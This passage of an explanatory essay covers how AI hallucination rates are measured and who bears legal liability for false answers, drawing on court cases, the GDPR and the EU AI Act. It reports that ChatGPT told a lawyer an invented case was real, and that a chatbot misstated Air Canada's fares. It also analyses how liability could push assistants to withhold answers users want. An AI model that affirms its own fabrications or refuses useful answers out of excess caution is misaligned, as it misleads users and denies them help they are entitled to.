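Whether the change could be chance depends on how many questions the test contains. With about 320 questions, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 4.2% would be 2.2 percentage points, enough to cover the drop to 2%. With 10,000, the margin would be 0.4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card, the technical document released with it, omits the number of test items and gives "barely any details" about the test. Both models' rates later returned to exactly their original values, so OpenAI probably restored its earlier results instead of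 running the test a third time.

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that last-minute changes are common, and that companies should report what changed in the test when they revise a score. OpenAI already does something similar in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where a dated change log explains revisions made to the alignment section on 9 September. A similar log for the launch post would have shown readers why the hallucination rate had changed.

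### Why hallucination rates differ between tests

Testers can get very different rates from the same answers. On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and replied "unsure" to 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. If it got the rest right, that is 32.7%. Here are four ways to turn those results into a failure rate:

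| What the tester counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 12% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions it didn't get right | 18% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions it attempted | 27% |
| Wrong answers and abstentions, out of all questions | 67% |

AA-Omniscience uses the second definition. The fourth rewards guessing, as ordinary tests do.

Error rates also depend on whether the tester counts claims or whole responses, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure. AIgazine gives both for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI tested on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. If errors were spread at random, about seven claims per response would account for the gap.

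Testers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. A test that counted only invented cases would have produced lower rates for the same tools.

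A test can change while keeping the same name. Anthropic made its test of how models handle false premises more difficult and warned that the new results were not comparable with those in its earlier system cards. Without that warning, readers might have attributed any drop in scores to a worse model rather than a harder test.

A useful published rate would therefore come with the kind and number of questions, the tools the model could use, how abstentions were counted, and the model's version and settings. For example, a company might report that it tested a named version of its assistant on 2,000 tax questions from real conversations, at the default setting and with web search on. The assistant answered 85% correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined to answer 10%. With the payoffs in the opening example, a user could calculate that relying on every answer yields 85 − 50 = 35 points per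 hundred questions. The user could not calculate this from a "5% hallucination rate" alone.

Outside testers have particular trouble identifying which model version people use. In its earlier trial, Full Fact tested three Gemini models because it couldn't tell which ones people were using in Google's apps. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* adds that answers can vary with the user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations. The company that runs the assistant knows these details, so it is in the best position to report results for the product people use.

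### Lawyers who file invented cases

A published error rate doesn't determine who is legally responsible when an error causes harm. Courts have dealt with this question most often when lawyers have relied on cases that don't exist.

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the chatbot had replied that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after the court raised doubts.

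Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer based in Paris, keeps a public database of legal decisions in which someone relied on material fabricated by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI. Between those dates, it grew by about five decisions a day.

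The database doesn't show how often lawyers' AI tools make things up, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. It also misses invented cases that no judge noticed. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, since Charlotin invites readers to send him cases he has missed. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that its copy of the data was out of date almost immediately.

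Courts have generally held the person who filed the document responsible, whatever tool produced it. This seems fair for lawyers, who have a professional duty to check their citations and can look up a case in minutes. UNC Law Library describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. The count is still rising, so the threat of sanctions hasn't stopped the problem, though the count might have risen faster without it.

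### A company's chatbot and its customers

A customer who asks a company's chatbot about the company's own rules has much less reason to check the answer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

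Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. It also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to think that one part was more accurate than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had been negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

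The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a company's statements about its own fares. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) also points out that the chatbot dates from before ChatGPT became popular. Still, the reasoning would apply just as well to a language model on a company's website. It would be harder to apply if someone asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares, because the airline would have no control over the answer.

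### Defamation claims against AI companies

False answers can also harm people who never used the assistant. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and sued OpenAI for defamation.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial, for several independent reasons. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could make mistakes, and he had soon established that the accusation was false, so he hadn't taken it as fact. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. A case in which readers believed the false statement and acted on it could end differently.

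Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that the company lost customers as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year over false statements its AI made about him. Meta settled in August 2025, so the case produced no ruling on who was responsible. Starbuck sued Google that October over similar statements. At the end of 2025, neither case against Google had reached a verdict.

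### False statements about people in European law

Someone in Europe may be able to act without proving any loss. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. People can also ask them to correct data about themselves.

The European privacy group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI. In 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure, the same kind of error that Kalai and colleagues use to explain hallucination. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. Li and colleagues recount that ChatGPT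 falsely said he had murdered his children. The story included true details about his family, which made it more believable. Noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, change the model and pay a fine.

Data protection authorities disagree about whether the rule applies to the model itself. In 2024 the authority in Hamburg argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to what an AI product receives and writes but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, concluded later that year that some models do contain personal data, and that regulators should decide case by case. If Hamburg is right, a company could comply by filtering a false statement out of its answers. Otherwise it might have to retrain the model, which costs much more and may not remove the error.

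A warning that answers may be wrong doesn't seem to be enough. The Board's ChatGPT taskforce concluded in 2024 that such notices help people avoid misreading the output but don't satisfy the duty of accuracy. Li and colleagues report that the Swedish authority recommends more active measures: connecting the model to reliable documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. These requirements and recommendations concern statements about identifiable people, so the GDPR doesn't help someone who gets a false answer about a drug or the climate.

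### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act doesn't fill that gap, because it contains no general duty for assistants to be truthful. Its accuracy rule covers "high-risk" systems, which are those meant for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. These systems must be appropriately accurate, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and how the developer measured it. The rule can cover a tool that helps judges research the law, but generally not one that helps lawyers do the same.

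Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-6 have other duties. They must document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks to society. Companies must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but this requirement does not cover whether the AI's answers are correct.

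Li and colleagues think European law already relies too heavily on accuracy. Like Illingworth, they worry that people will stop checking answers as errors become rarer. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 10% of its answers and users check half of its answers. If the error rate fell to 5% but users stopped checking, they would miss just as many errors. That is a good reason to require clear signs of uncertainty as well as accuracy. But many people don't check much now, so it is a weak reason to tolerate errors.

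### Who should pay for a false answer

The main argument for making developers liable is that they can do the most to prevent errors. They choose the training data and rewards, decide when a model should decline to answer, and can measure how often it is wrong. A user who can't recognise a false answer can't do any of this. If a company keeps the income from its assistant while others bear the harm from its errors, it has too little reason to reduce them.

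Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for injuries caused by a defect even if the maker wasn't careless. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. Courts will therefore have to decide whether a wrong drug dose from an assistant is a defect in the software or only bad information.

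The main objection to liability is that it could make assistants evasive. The user in the opening example gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 10 from a wrong one, so they want any answer with more than a 91% chance of being right. Suppose the company earns 0.05 points from each right answer. If it pays nothing for errors, it does best by always answering. If it pays for all the harm, it does best by withholding every answer with less than a 99.5% chance of being right, including many the user would want. If it paid a twentieth of the harm, it would choose the user's threshold, but people who were harmed would recover very little.

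These figures leave out the customers an evasive assistant would lose, and that loss would push the company towards answering more. They also cover only answering and refusing, though the assistant could show a doubtful answer with a warning. The effect of liability therefore depends partly on which warnings courts accept as a defence. If a general notice is enough, users who ignored it bear the loss, and companies gain little legally from marking individual answers. If only a specific warning counts, companies have a reason to find out which answers are doubtful and mark those. But they might mark nearly every answer to be safe, so a court would need to check how often the same warning appears on correct answers.

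Whether it is fair to blame a user for ignoring a warning also depends on how easily that user could have checked the answer. A lawyer can look up a case, but a patient may have no quick way to verify a dose. Walters could not have heeded a warning, because Riehl was the one using ChatGPT. If Riehl had believed the accusation and published it, a warning on his screen would not have protected Walters.
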